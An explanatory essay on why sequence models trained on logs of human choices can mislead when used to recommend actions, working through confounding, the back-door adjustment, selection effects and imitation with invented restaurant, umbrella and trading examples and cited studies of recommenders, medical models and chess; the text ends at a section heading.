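# Why sequence models trained on logged human choices can fail when used to recommend actions

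## What a model learns from a record of choices

A sequence model is a program that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The best-known examples are language models, which predict the next word or part of a word in a text. The same method works on any ordered record, including records of what people did, such as the films they watched, the drugs their doctors prescribed, or the way an expert moved a robot arm. A model that predicts such choices well can be used to advise a person (the recipient) by recommending the action it predicts for people in the recipient's position. Whether this is sound depends on what the model learned from the record.

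A log is a record of situations, the choices that people (the choosers) made in them and, sometimes, the outcomes. Here is an invented log from a restaurant.

| Diner | Situation | Order | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday, cold, alone | lentil soup | 4 of 5 |
| Ana | Friday, warm, with friends | grilled fish | 5 of 5 |
| Ben | Monday, cold, alone | lentil soup | 4 of 5 |
| Ben | Friday, warm, with friends | steak | 5 of 5 |
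| Carla | Monday, cold, alone | sandwich | 3 of 5 |

To train a model on this record, an engineer writes out each diner's visits as one sequence, so Ana's record becomes "Monday, cold, alone, lentil soup, 4, Friday, warm" and so on. Real logs have a similar structure. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues, 2025) describes a music service's log in which each entry contains the context (such as the device and the part of the app), the track, and the feedback (such as a like or a skip). Other logs have no outcome column. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses only lists of the items each user interacted with.

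Every log also leaves things out. The restaurant's has no column for Ana's shellfish allergy, for the fish Ben had at lunch, or for the waiter's warning to Carla that the soup would take twenty minutes. (The ratings run high, as they tend to when people order what they expect to like.)

Engineers now train models on logs in several fields. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a Netflix recommender that predicts a member's future events from past ones, with 2 trillion recorded behaviours in each training cycle. In medicine, *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the medical-records company Epic, trained on the charts of 172 million people to predict the next event in a patient's chart. Robotics relies on imitating experts, which *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) still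 calls a core mechanism for turning demonstrations into behaviour. The system in *VioLA* (2026), for example, learns control policies for humanoid robots from human data. Language models that give advice are first trained to predict text that people wrote, and some also train on choices directly. According to ZenML's *LLM-Native Recommendation System at Scale*, Netflix's GenRec is trained to reply with a record of what the member actually did.

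*RecoGEM* (2026), which describes serving software for recommenders of this type, reports an average of 400 million daily users for the applications the software serves.

### Training on log-loss

At each point in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every item that could come next. The log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the item that did come next. This loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

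Suppose the restaurant's full log has 100 cold Mondays with a diner alone, and on 70 of them the diner ordered soup and on 30 a sandwich. If the model gives soup probability $q$, its average loss on those evenings is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.61 at $q = 0.7$, and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so the minimum is at $q = 0.7$, the frequency of soup in the log. A model that was certain of soup would have infinite loss the first time someone ordered a sandwich.

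The same argument applies to every history, so training moves the model towards P(next choice | history), the probability of the next choice given the history. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report on sequence models that act, notes that predicting this way is optimal in expectation for log-loss. A model with the best possible loss has probabilities that match the frequencies in the log. It still can't predict each diner's order with certainty, which is why the best possible loss above is 0.61 rather than zero. Its probabilities also don't measure whether soup is a good order, because no rating appears in $L(q)$. If the engineer leaves the ratings in the sequence, the model learns to predict them by matching frequencies too. After soup on a cold Monday, the probability it gives to a rating of 4 is about the share of soup orders on cold Mondays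 that were rated 4 in the log.

In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used Comet, a family of earlier Epic models, to simulate the coming year 25 times for each of 20,000 patients. Particular diagnoses, medications, lab tests and procedures occurred about as often in the simulations as in the same patients' real records. This close agreement is impressive, and plausibly useful to a hospital planning its beds. For medications, though, the agreement is with what doctors prescribed, and Waxler and colleagues list errors in clinical practice among the limitations of their data.

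It helps to have a word for what the model has copied. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For lone diners on cold Mondays, the choosers' policy is soup with probability 0.7 and a sandwich with probability 0.3. (Strictly, this is a blend of many people's policies. Ben may order soup every time and Carla never, and the model separates them only as far as their histories do.)

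Imitation means taking or recommending the action that the model predicts a chooser would take. Ortega and colleagues consider sampling from the predicted probabilities, which would give soup to seven recipients in ten. The recommenders in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* return the most probable item, which would give everyone soup. Khrylchenko and colleagues state that next-item prediction "corresponds to policy imitation". An earlier recommender had selected many of the tracks in their log, so predicting the next item partly imitates that recommender. They also train their model to predict users' feedback, because the choice of items alone doesn't capture what users prefer.

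A policy can also be based on the expected effects of actions rather than on habit. *Causal Inference and Predicting Counterfactuals II*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Sontag, 2019), gives the example of treating a patient if the treatment's expected effect is positive for patients with that medical history. Following this rule requires knowing the treatment's effect, but P(next choice | history) only describes how often doctors give the treatment.

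### Seeing an umbrella and handing one over

A log with outcomes in it looks as though it should settle what an action does: compare the people who took the action with the people who didn't. This can go badly wrong even in a simple case. Suppose a woman looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to take an umbrella, and that someone across the street keeps a log of 1,000 days. (The numbers are invented.)

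| Weather | Umbrella | Days | Days she got home dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | 270 | 216 |
| Rain | no | 30 | 3 |
| No rain | yes | 70 | 70 |
| No rain | no | 630 | 630 |

Seeing her leave with an umbrella is good evidence of rain. It rained on 270 of the 340 umbrella days (79%), compared with 30% of all days. Using an action as evidence in this way is called conditioning on the action, and the resulting probability is written P(outcome | action).

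Now suppose a friend hands her an umbrella on a day picked without regard to the weather. Her carrying it is then no evidence of rain, so the chance of rain is still 30%. An intervention sets an action from outside, so that the action carries no information about the usual reasons for it. The probability of an outcome under an intervention is written P(outcome | do(action)).

Conditioning and intervention lead to opposite conclusions about whether carrying an umbrella helps her get home dry. She got home dry on 286 of 340 days with an umbrella (84%) and on 633 of 660 days without one (96%). Someone who took these figures as advice would leave the umbrella at home. But on rainy days the umbrella raised her chances of getting home dry from 10% to 80%, and on other days it made no difference.

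The weather causes the trouble because it influences both whether she takes the umbrella and whether she gets wet. Anything that influences both a choice and its outcome is called a confounder. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to the fairly healthy. Patients who get the expensive treatments will have worse outcomes even if both kinds work equally well.

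The 84% and 96% figures are still correct as predictions. Someone who sees only whether she has the umbrella should use them to bet on whether she gets home dry, and a model trained on the log without its weather column would converge on them. Kaddour and colleagues call a model's reliance on such associations "a feature, not a bug", since ignoring a useful clue would waste information. The error is to read the predictions as the effect of the umbrella.

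Epic's researchers make this distinction about their own models. One test in *Curiosity-0826-4B* is to predict blood-sugar and cholesterol results 60 to 120 days after a doctor starts or changes a medication, and the new model's error was 18% to 46% lower than its predecessor's. The model is given the chart up to an order that a doctor actually wrote, so this is conditioning. Nagarathnam and colleagues caution that it is not equivalent to estimating the causal effect of changing care. Waxler and colleagues likewise left questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" (metformin is a diabetes drug) to future work.

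### The back-door adjustment

If the log includes the confounder, a short formula recovers the effect of the intervention. Write $a$ for the action (taking an umbrella), $o$ for the outcome (getting home dry) and $z$ for the confounder (the weather). The back-door adjustment is

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(o \mid a, z)\, P(z)$$

The left side is the probability of outcome $o$ if someone sets the action to $a$. The sign $\sum_z$ means that we calculate the expression after it for each possible value of $z$ and add the results. $P(o \mid a, z)$ is the probability of $o$ among cases with action $a$ and confounder value $z$, and $P(z)$ is the share of all cases with that value of $z$, regardless of the action taken. For the umbrella this gives 0.80 × 0.30 + 1.00 × 0.70 = 0.94, and for no umbrella 0.10 × 0.30 + 1.00 × 0.70 = 0.73. Handing her an umbrella on a random day therefore raises her chance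 of staying dry by 21 percentage points, whereas in the raw comparison her chance was 12 points lower with an umbrella.

Plain conditioning uses almost the same sum:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_z P(o \mid a, z)\, P(z \mid a)$$

Only the weights change. $P(z \mid a)$ is the frequency of weather $z$ on the days when she chose to take the umbrella, and 79% of those days were rainy. Under an intervention, the weather no longer affects whether she takes the umbrella, so the correct weight for rain is 30%, its frequency across all days.

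The formula has two requirements, which Sontag glosses as "No hidden confounders" and "All actions possible".

The log has to record the confounder. Without the weather column, only the totals of 286 of 340 and 633 of 660 remain, and they are equally consistent with umbrellas making people wetter. Logging another million days would make those two percentages more precise but wouldn't help identify the effect. Someone also has to know that the recorded column is a confounder. If the log had a column for wet sleeves instead of the weather, the same arithmetic would give a wrong answer, because wet sleeves are a result of going without an umbrella in the rain. The data alone can't show which columns are causes and which are results. Kaddour and colleagues show that a diagram in which rain makes the pavement slippery and one with the arrows reversed can fit the same observations equally well.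 A low log-loss therefore doesn't indicate that a model has the causes the right way round.

The other requirement is overlap, meaning that every option was sometimes taken in every kind of situation ($P(a \mid z) > 0$ for every $a$ and $z$). The umbrella log barely meets it. She forgot her umbrella on 30 rainy days, and the 10% figure rests on the three when she stayed dry. If she had never forgotten it on a rainy day, that row would be empty and nobody could calculate the 0.73. A trained model would still output a number for rain without an umbrella, but it would be extrapolating from other kinds of day.

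Sequence models have an advantage on the first of these requirements because they condition on the whole recorded history, which can be thousands of items long. If that history contains everything the chooser's decision depended on, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues show this with a toy game about two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. In the umbrella log, too, once we know it is raining, 80% is the right figure both for seeing an umbrella and for handing one over.

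Adding detail to the history also makes overlap harder to get, because each extra detail divides the log into smaller groups. For a series of decisions, Sontag requires every action to be possible at every step, given all the states and actions before it. The patient charts in *Curiosity-0826-4B* average about 1,685 items each, and almost no two patients can share a history that long. Any comparison between patients who got a drug and those who didn't therefore depends on which histories the model treats as alike, and the model learned to group histories to predict what comes next.

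## Predicting a choice and recommending one

Someone recommending an action can easily confuse four different quantities. Suppose that 60 of the restaurant's 100 lone diners on cold Mondays like lentils and 40 don't, and that the log doesn't record who belongs to which group. The numbers are invented, and the ratings are averages.

| Diners | Order soup | Order a sandwich | Rating given to soup | Rating given to a sandwich |
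|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like lentils (60) | 56 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Don't like lentils (40) | 14 | 26 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Write $h$ for a person's recorded history, $a$ for an action, $Y$ for the outcome (here the rating) and $E$ for an average.

- $P(a \mid h)$ is how often people with this history take the action. For soup it is 70%.
- $E[Y \mid a, h]$ is how things went for those who took it. The soup orders got 4.1 on average and the sandwich orders 3.9.
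- $E[Y \mid do(a), h]$ is how things would go if everyone with this history got it. A kitchen that served only soup would average 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.7, and one that served only sandwiches 3.9.
- $E[Y \mid do(\text{recommend } a), h]$ is how things would go if someone recommended the action and each recipient was free to decline.

Soup is the more popular dish and gets better ratings from those who order it, but serving it to everyone would leave the diners less happy than serving everyone a sandwich.

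The effect of a recommendation depends on who changes their mind. Without advice, the 100 diners average 4.04 points. Suppose the waiter recommends the sandwich, and 10 of the 14 soup-eaters who don't like lentils switch to it. Each of them gains 1.4 points, and the average rises to 4.18. That is better than serving either dish to everyone, because the diners who love lentils ignore him. If he recommends soup instead, and 10 of the 26 sandwich-eaters who don't like lentils switch, the average falls to 3.90. The waiter can't learn from a log of unadvised orders which diners would follow his advice.

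### The case for copying

Imitation picks the action using only $P(a \mid h)$. Anyone who defends it as a way of giving advice therefore needs a reason to expect that the usual choice is also the one with the best effect. A reasonable argument for this has four premises:

1. The choosers wanted what the recipient wants.
2. They chose competently: given what they knew, they mostly took the action that best served what they wanted.
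3. The recommender has the information they had.
4. The recipient resembles them, so what served them would serve the recipient too.

If all of these conditions hold, the conclusion follows. Because the choosers are competent and share the recipient's goals, the usual choice among those who knew a given set of facts is the action with the best expected effect on what the recipient cares about. A recommender with the same facts can identify the right choosers to copy, and their choice also suits the recipient because the recipient resembles them. This argument is appealing because the model needs no knowledge of causes. It copies the choices of people who had already worked out what their actions would do.

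The information premise fails in the restaurant example because the diners knew whether they liked lentils, and the log doesn't record that. Even with a complete log, the argument would still fail if the choosers wanted something else or chose badly.

### What people click on and what they want

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos and has coped by buying only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry's predictions are accurate, since the owner does eat whatever Doritos are in the house.

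They call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to identify a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from it. By a preference they mean what a person would choose with more deliberation. As with the umbrella log and its missing weather column, more data doesn't solve the problem, because records of what people eat don't show whether they regret it.

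The pantry is fictional, but social media feeds work in a similar way. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in a random order and reported, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

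Overall, participants valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they valued the algorithm's selection less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one.

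These results are less damning than the pantry story. Engagement has some relation to what people say they want, and a ranking built on it did marginally better than no ranking. But the gain was only 0.06 standard deviations, which is very small for an algorithm with so much data on each user, and for politics the shared-goals premise seems to fail outright. A furious reply to a tweet gives the algorithm a strong signal, but the user may well wish they had never seen the tweet.

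It's also unclear how far to trust the survey answers. Milli and colleagues built a third feed by re-ranking about twenty tweets per person by stated preference, and it contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's selection. But most of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. On reflection, people might want something better than this feed too. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and twenty tweets is a small pool to choose from.

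An audit of this kind compares lists of tweets, but learning how a different ranking would affect people requires changing what they see. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, researchers later measured the effect of a recommendation policy this way, with 1,256 American users of the same platform (by then called X) during the 2024 election campaign. They filtered hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts out of feeds in real time and found that a feed's ranking directly affects political hostility.

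### Choices made in a hurry

People can also choose badly even when they want the right thing. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether rushed choices make worse training data. They asked participants to pick four films from a series of recommendations, each shown with the recommender's name. The researchers assigned these names at random, using names that signal race and gender, so films recommended by people of the participant's own group were on average no better than the rest. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a less stressful clock.

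In the first experiment, with 981 participants, those with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if someone from their own group recommended it. Those in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely, against a baseline of about 18%. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

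A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points when they were not rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still ranked own-group films 1.9 places higher when trained on the unrushed choices and 3.3 places higher when trained on the rushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and reveals a bias too small to detect in the raw data. They may be right, but an algorithm trained on a few thousand choices can also turn a chance difference into a consistent ranking. The rushed participants also showed, if anything, the smaller bias, so the experiment adds little evidence that haste was responsible.

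The same researchers also audited Facebook. They watched the screens of 662 American users, recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed, and asked the user to rate how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts with the same rating, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The users' ratings showed no such preference. In India, with 200 users and religion in place of race, the gap was 1.11 places. People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends, showed no detectable gap in either country.

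Agan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how people use the two features. In a separate survey, users reported putting more thought into whom to add as a friend than into how to react to a post. This explanation is plausible, though the two algorithms surely differ in other ways that outsiders can't see. The researchers also asked different questions about the two features. For suggested friends, they asked how familiar the person was, rather than how much the user wanted to add them.

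For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each had reacted to or commented on. Posts by friends of the user's own race made up

- 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see,
- 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed them,
- 59.9% of the last ten they had interacted with.

An algorithm that learned to match the last of these figures would predict behaviour well but exceed what users said they wanted by 15 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from News Feed itself, since people can only react to posts they see.

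Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics: ranking by stated preference showed people more content from their own side. They suggest that favouring one's political group may be partly a deliberate preference, unlike the racial bias on Facebook. If so, a designer can't assume that slower choices are less biased in every respect.

Experts make hurried and careless choices as well. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They knew of no algorithm that took fatigue into account when automating medical judgements, and the hours a radiologist had already worked are typically missing from the data. A model trained on radiologists' readings learns to predict what they write down, including when they are tired.

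### Language models that expect good choices

Some language models seem to predict people's choices as if the competence premise were true. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked several models to predict which of two gambles people would pick, for example a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They had records of people's choices for 9,831 such problems. They measured rationality by expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

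People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of picking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the actual choices. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. Departing from expected value can be the right choice, as when someone who needs $5 for the bus home takes a certain $5 over a gamble. But such needs can't easily explain all of people's departures from the rule, since people tend to seek risk when a gain is improbable and avoid it when the gain is likely.

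The same assumption affects how a model interprets choices. In another test, a person picks one of several sets of objects, and the model has to infer which objects the person likes. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.95 with those of a rational-choice model and at 0.97 with those of people, so people seem to expect more rationality from others than they show themselves. A recommender that interprets a log this way would infer from the empty bags that the pantry's owner wants more Doritos.

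Further training can reduce the prediction error. *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), a report by the British behavioural-science company the Behavioural Insights Team, describes a project that trained an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Such training helps anyone who wants to simulate people, but it makes a model's advice worse if the model recommends whatever it predicts people will choose. If most people take the worse of two gambles, a model that predicts them accurately will recommend the worse gamble. GPT-4o's mistaken predictions would have been better advice for anyone trying to make money.

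### How an imitator can beat its teachers

An imitator can do better than the people it copies, because it can combine what many of them know while discarding many of their mistakes. People's choices also reflect knowledge they may never have put into words, and even their automatic choices are often good. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in predictable settings where people have had practice.

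The clearest demonstration comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained sequence models to predict the next character in written records of games between people on the website Lichess. They trained three models, using games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers estimated each model's own rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

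The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how closely a model's choices follow its predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves with the probabilities it predicts. Near 0, it picks the most probable move almost every time. With the temperature near 0, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the strongest players in its training data.

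Zhang and colleagues also prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't produce this effect in their setting, where each of $k$ experts is equally likely to have supplied any given choice. Write $R(f_i)$ for the average reward of expert $i$'s policy and $\bar f$ for the blend of all the experts' policies, which is what a model with the best possible log-loss learns. Then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

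The blend earns the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member.

Picking the most probable move avoids this limit because it works like a vote. Suppose 60% of players find the winning move in a position and the rest make various blunders. Sampling from their moves gives the winning move 60% of the time, while picking the most common move gives it every time.

An imitator that picks the most common choice can do well even if most of the experts it learned from are guessing. Suppose there are ten options, and one of three experts knows the right one while the other two pick at random. The average probability of the right option is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 40%, and that of each wrong option is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 7%. If each expert knows a different part of the subject, the imitator does well in all three parts, which no single expert can do. This is the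 most favourable case for the view that logs contain usable expertise.

In the chess experiments, a small share of positions accounted for much of the improvement. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the probability of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

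To explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player with random mistakes added. As evidence, they show that moves in common positions were less varied in the higher-rated group's games. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares only three datasets. They describe the overall result as "just denoising of errors" rather than evidence of new abstract reasoning.

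How much an imitator can gain therefore depends on whether the choosers' errors are independent. Suppose many people estimate how long a walk takes. Person $i$'s estimate is

$$x_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $t$ is the true time, $b$ is an error that everyone shares and $e_i$ is that person's own error, which is zero on average and unrelated to anyone else's. The average of $n$ estimates is

$$\bar x = t + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

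If the personal errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, their average over 400 people has a standard deviation of 10/√400 = 0.5 minutes. The shared error doesn't shrink. If the walk takes 30 minutes and everyone forgets the hill, which adds 5 minutes, the average will be very close to 25, and adding more people will tend to bring it even closer to 25.

Always picking the most common choice can make a shared error more frequent. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a given position, sampling from their moves repeats it 60% of the time, while picking the most common move repeats it every time.

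Baseball umpires make a shared error of this kind. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan reproduce a chart of umpires' calls in which the zone is an irregular oval, shorter and wider than it should be. A robot umpire trained on those calls would learn the oval, and adding calls from more umpires would only make it learn the oval more precisely.

The Behavioural Insights Team describes an experiment in which people looked at faces that researchers had designed to be evenly split between happy and sad. People called the faces sad 53% of the time, and a model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. When the model then advised people, they came to say "sad" 61% of the time. Advice from other people didn't have this effect. An algorithm that favours the more likely answer tends to increase a slight bias, which may explain the result, although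 the report doesn't establish this.

Chess also suits imitation for reasons that have little to do with averaging. Nearly all players want to win, the moves so far contain almost everything they need to know about the position, and a good move is good whoever plays it. The premises about goals, information and resemblance therefore need little defence, and only the competence premise is in doubt. In the restaurant, though, most of the people who ordered a sandwich did so because they didn't like lentils, not by mistake. A model that always picks the most common order treats their 26 sandwiches as if they were mistakes, and recommends the soup.

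## Why records of choices show mostly choices that turned out well

Most of the diners who ordered lentil soup in the last example liked lentils. This is selection on expected benefit, where people choose an option mainly when they have reason to think it will suit them. A log of such choices records how each option worked out for people it was likely to suit, which can be a poor guide for anyone else.

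### A spicy dish and a mild one

Suppose a restaurant serves one spicy dish and one mild dish. Half of its diners love spice and half don't. The diners know which group they are in, but the log doesn't record it. Those who love spice order the spicy dish 90% of the time, and the others order it 10% of the time. Here are 1,000 orders, with invented numbers.

| Diners | Order | Number of orders | Chance of being satisfied | Satisfied diners |
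|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love spice | spicy | 450 | 0.9 | 405 |
| Love spice | mild | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Don't love spice | spicy | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Don't love spice | mild | 450 | 0.8 | 360 |

Without the column for taste, the log contains 500 spicy orders with 415 satisfied diners (0.83) and 500 mild orders with 390 satisfied diners (0.78), so the spicy dish looks better.

Now suppose a waiter picks the dish for a diner whose taste he doesn't know. She loves spice with probability 0.5, so

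$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid do(\text{spicy})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid do(\text{mild})) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.70$$

The mild dish is better for her by 15 percentage points, although the spicy dish is 5 points ahead in the log. The log is misleading because spice lovers placed 450 of the 500 spicy orders. The spicy dish's logged satisfaction rate of 0.83 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, which gives spice lovers' satisfaction a weight of 0.9 instead of the 0.5 that is right for a stranger. The back-door adjustment would correct the weights, but it needs the column for taste.

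Both dishes look better in the log than they would be for a random diner, the spicy one by 0.28 and the mild one by 0.08. A short formula gives the size of this bonus. Write $Y_a$ for the chance that option $a$ would satisfy a given person, and $e_a$ for that person's propensity to take it, meaning the probability that they choose it. Then

$$E[Y \mid a] = E[Y \mid do(a)] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_a, e_a)}{P(a)}$$

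The covariance, Cov, is positive when the people more likely to take the option are also the people it suits better. For the spicy dish, each group's satisfaction is 0.35 away from the average of 0.55, and each group's propensity is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5. The covariance is 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, and dividing by 0.5 gives the bonus of 0.28. For the mild dish, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the bonus is 0.08.

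The spicy dish gets the larger bonus because people disagree about it more. A dish that everyone liked equally would get no bonus, however carefully people chose. A recommender that ranks options by their average outcome in a log therefore tends to favour divisive options, which are risky to recommend to a stranger.

### What the imitator loses

When the diners choose for themselves, 805 out of 1,000 are satisfied, a rate of 0.805. An imitator that has no information about the next diner predicts each dish with probability 0.5. If it recommends dishes with those probabilities and the diners follow its recommendations, the expected satisfaction rate is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.625. The rate is lower because the imitator recommends each dish as often as the diners ordered it, but without matching the dish to the diner.

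| Who picks the dish, and how | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| A waiter who knows every diner's taste | 0.85 |
| The diners themselves | 0.805 |
| A waiter who always recommends the mild dish | 0.70 |
| An imitator that samples from its predictions | 0.625 |
| A waiter who always recommends the dish with the better record | 0.55 |

Picking the most common order, which worked well in chess, doesn't help here. The two dishes are equally common in this log, and if a few more people had ordered the spicy one, the imitator would recommend it to everybody and get 0.55.

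These diners want what the recipient wants, and nine times out of ten they order the dish that suits them better. As with the lentil soup, copying them fails because the imitator doesn't know what they knew. Often the recipient doesn't know it either. A regular who knows her own taste can ignore the waiter, so his advice matters most to someone who has never tried the cuisine and, unlike the diners in the log, doesn't know which dishes suit her.

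When people choose better, the log can become more misleading. If lovers of spice always ordered the spicy dish and everyone else always ordered the other one, the spicy dish would average 0.90 in the log and the other dish 0.80. Served to random diners, they would still average 0.55 and 0.70.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. An expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from intuition or private data. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, and so always makes a profit. Someone then trains a model on a log of these trades that leaves out what the trader knew.

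If rises and falls are equally common, the model predicts "buy" half the time and "sell" half the time. After either action it predicts a profit, because every trade in the log made one. These predictions are perfect for the expert's trades. But if the model trades by sampling from its own predictions, about half of its trades will lose money, and it will still predict a profit from each one. In the notation used earlier, P(profit | buy) is 1 and P(profit | do(buy)) is 0.5.

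The trader's log also has no overlap. In the restaurant, 50 people who didn't love spice ordered the spicy dish anyway, so someone who recovered the column for taste could work out how badly that went. The expert trader never bought before a fall, so the log would contain no example of that mistake even with the missing column restored.

### More orders, or more about each diner

As with the umbrella log, collecting more orders would only make the restaurant's figures more precise. The spicy dish's recorded figure would get closer to 0.83, but the waiter needs the figure 0.55.

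Suppose the diners at a second restaurant all have the same taste and choose by tossing a coin, and that the spicy dish satisfies 83% of them and the mild dish 78%. If each diner visits once, the log will have the same frequencies as the first restaurant's, with half the orders spicy and the same satisfaction rate for each dish. But at the second restaurant the waiter should recommend the spicy dish. Because the logs match and the right advice differs, nobody could work out the right advice from such a log alone, whatever its size. Douglas and colleagues likewise point out that training a larger model on more data of the same kind doesn't remove the error, because the error comes from the structure of the data.

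A log that follows each diner over several visits is different. Suppose that a diner's orders are independent given their taste, so that once we know whether someone loves spice, their last order tells us nothing more about their next one. Someone who ordered the spicy dish last time then loves spice with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The spicy dish has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 chance of satisfying this diner, and the mild dish has a 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62 chance, so the waiter should now recommend the spicy dish. For someone whose last order was mild, the chances are 0.27 for the spicy dish and 0.78 for the mild dish, so the waiter should recommend the mild dish.

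The waiter can match the 0.805 that diners average by themselves if he knows one earlier order from each diner and always recommends it again. Half of the diners then get 0.83 and half get 0.78. An imitator that picks the most probable order gives the same advice, because it predicts an 82% chance that a diner will repeat the last order. An imitator that samples from its predictions averages 0.74. Repeat visits would also distinguish the two restaurants, because diners who toss a coin repeat their last order only half the time.

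After two spicy orders in a row, the probability that a diner loves spice is almost 99%. The fact that past choices can reveal a user's tastes is the best argument for training on long histories, and it explains why recommenders that have a user's history can work well even though they are trained only on choices.

However, orders aren't always independent given taste. If the same friend ordered for the table on both evenings, two spicy orders are only one piece of evidence. A history also reveals only what stays the same between visits, so it can show that Ana usually likes spice but not that she has a stomach ache tonight.

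Imitation can also lead to bad recommendations when the history includes outcomes. Suppose a diner ordered the spicy dish once and was not satisfied. This happens to 10% of spice lovers who order it and 80% of other diners who do, so the probability that she loves spice falls from 0.9 to 0.53. The mild dish is now the better recommendation, with a 0.69 probability of satisfying her, compared with 0.57 for the spicy dish. But if she orders as other diners do, she will still choose the spicy dish next with probability 0.52, so an imitator that picks the most probable order will recommend it.

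### Three ways a log fills up with good outcomes

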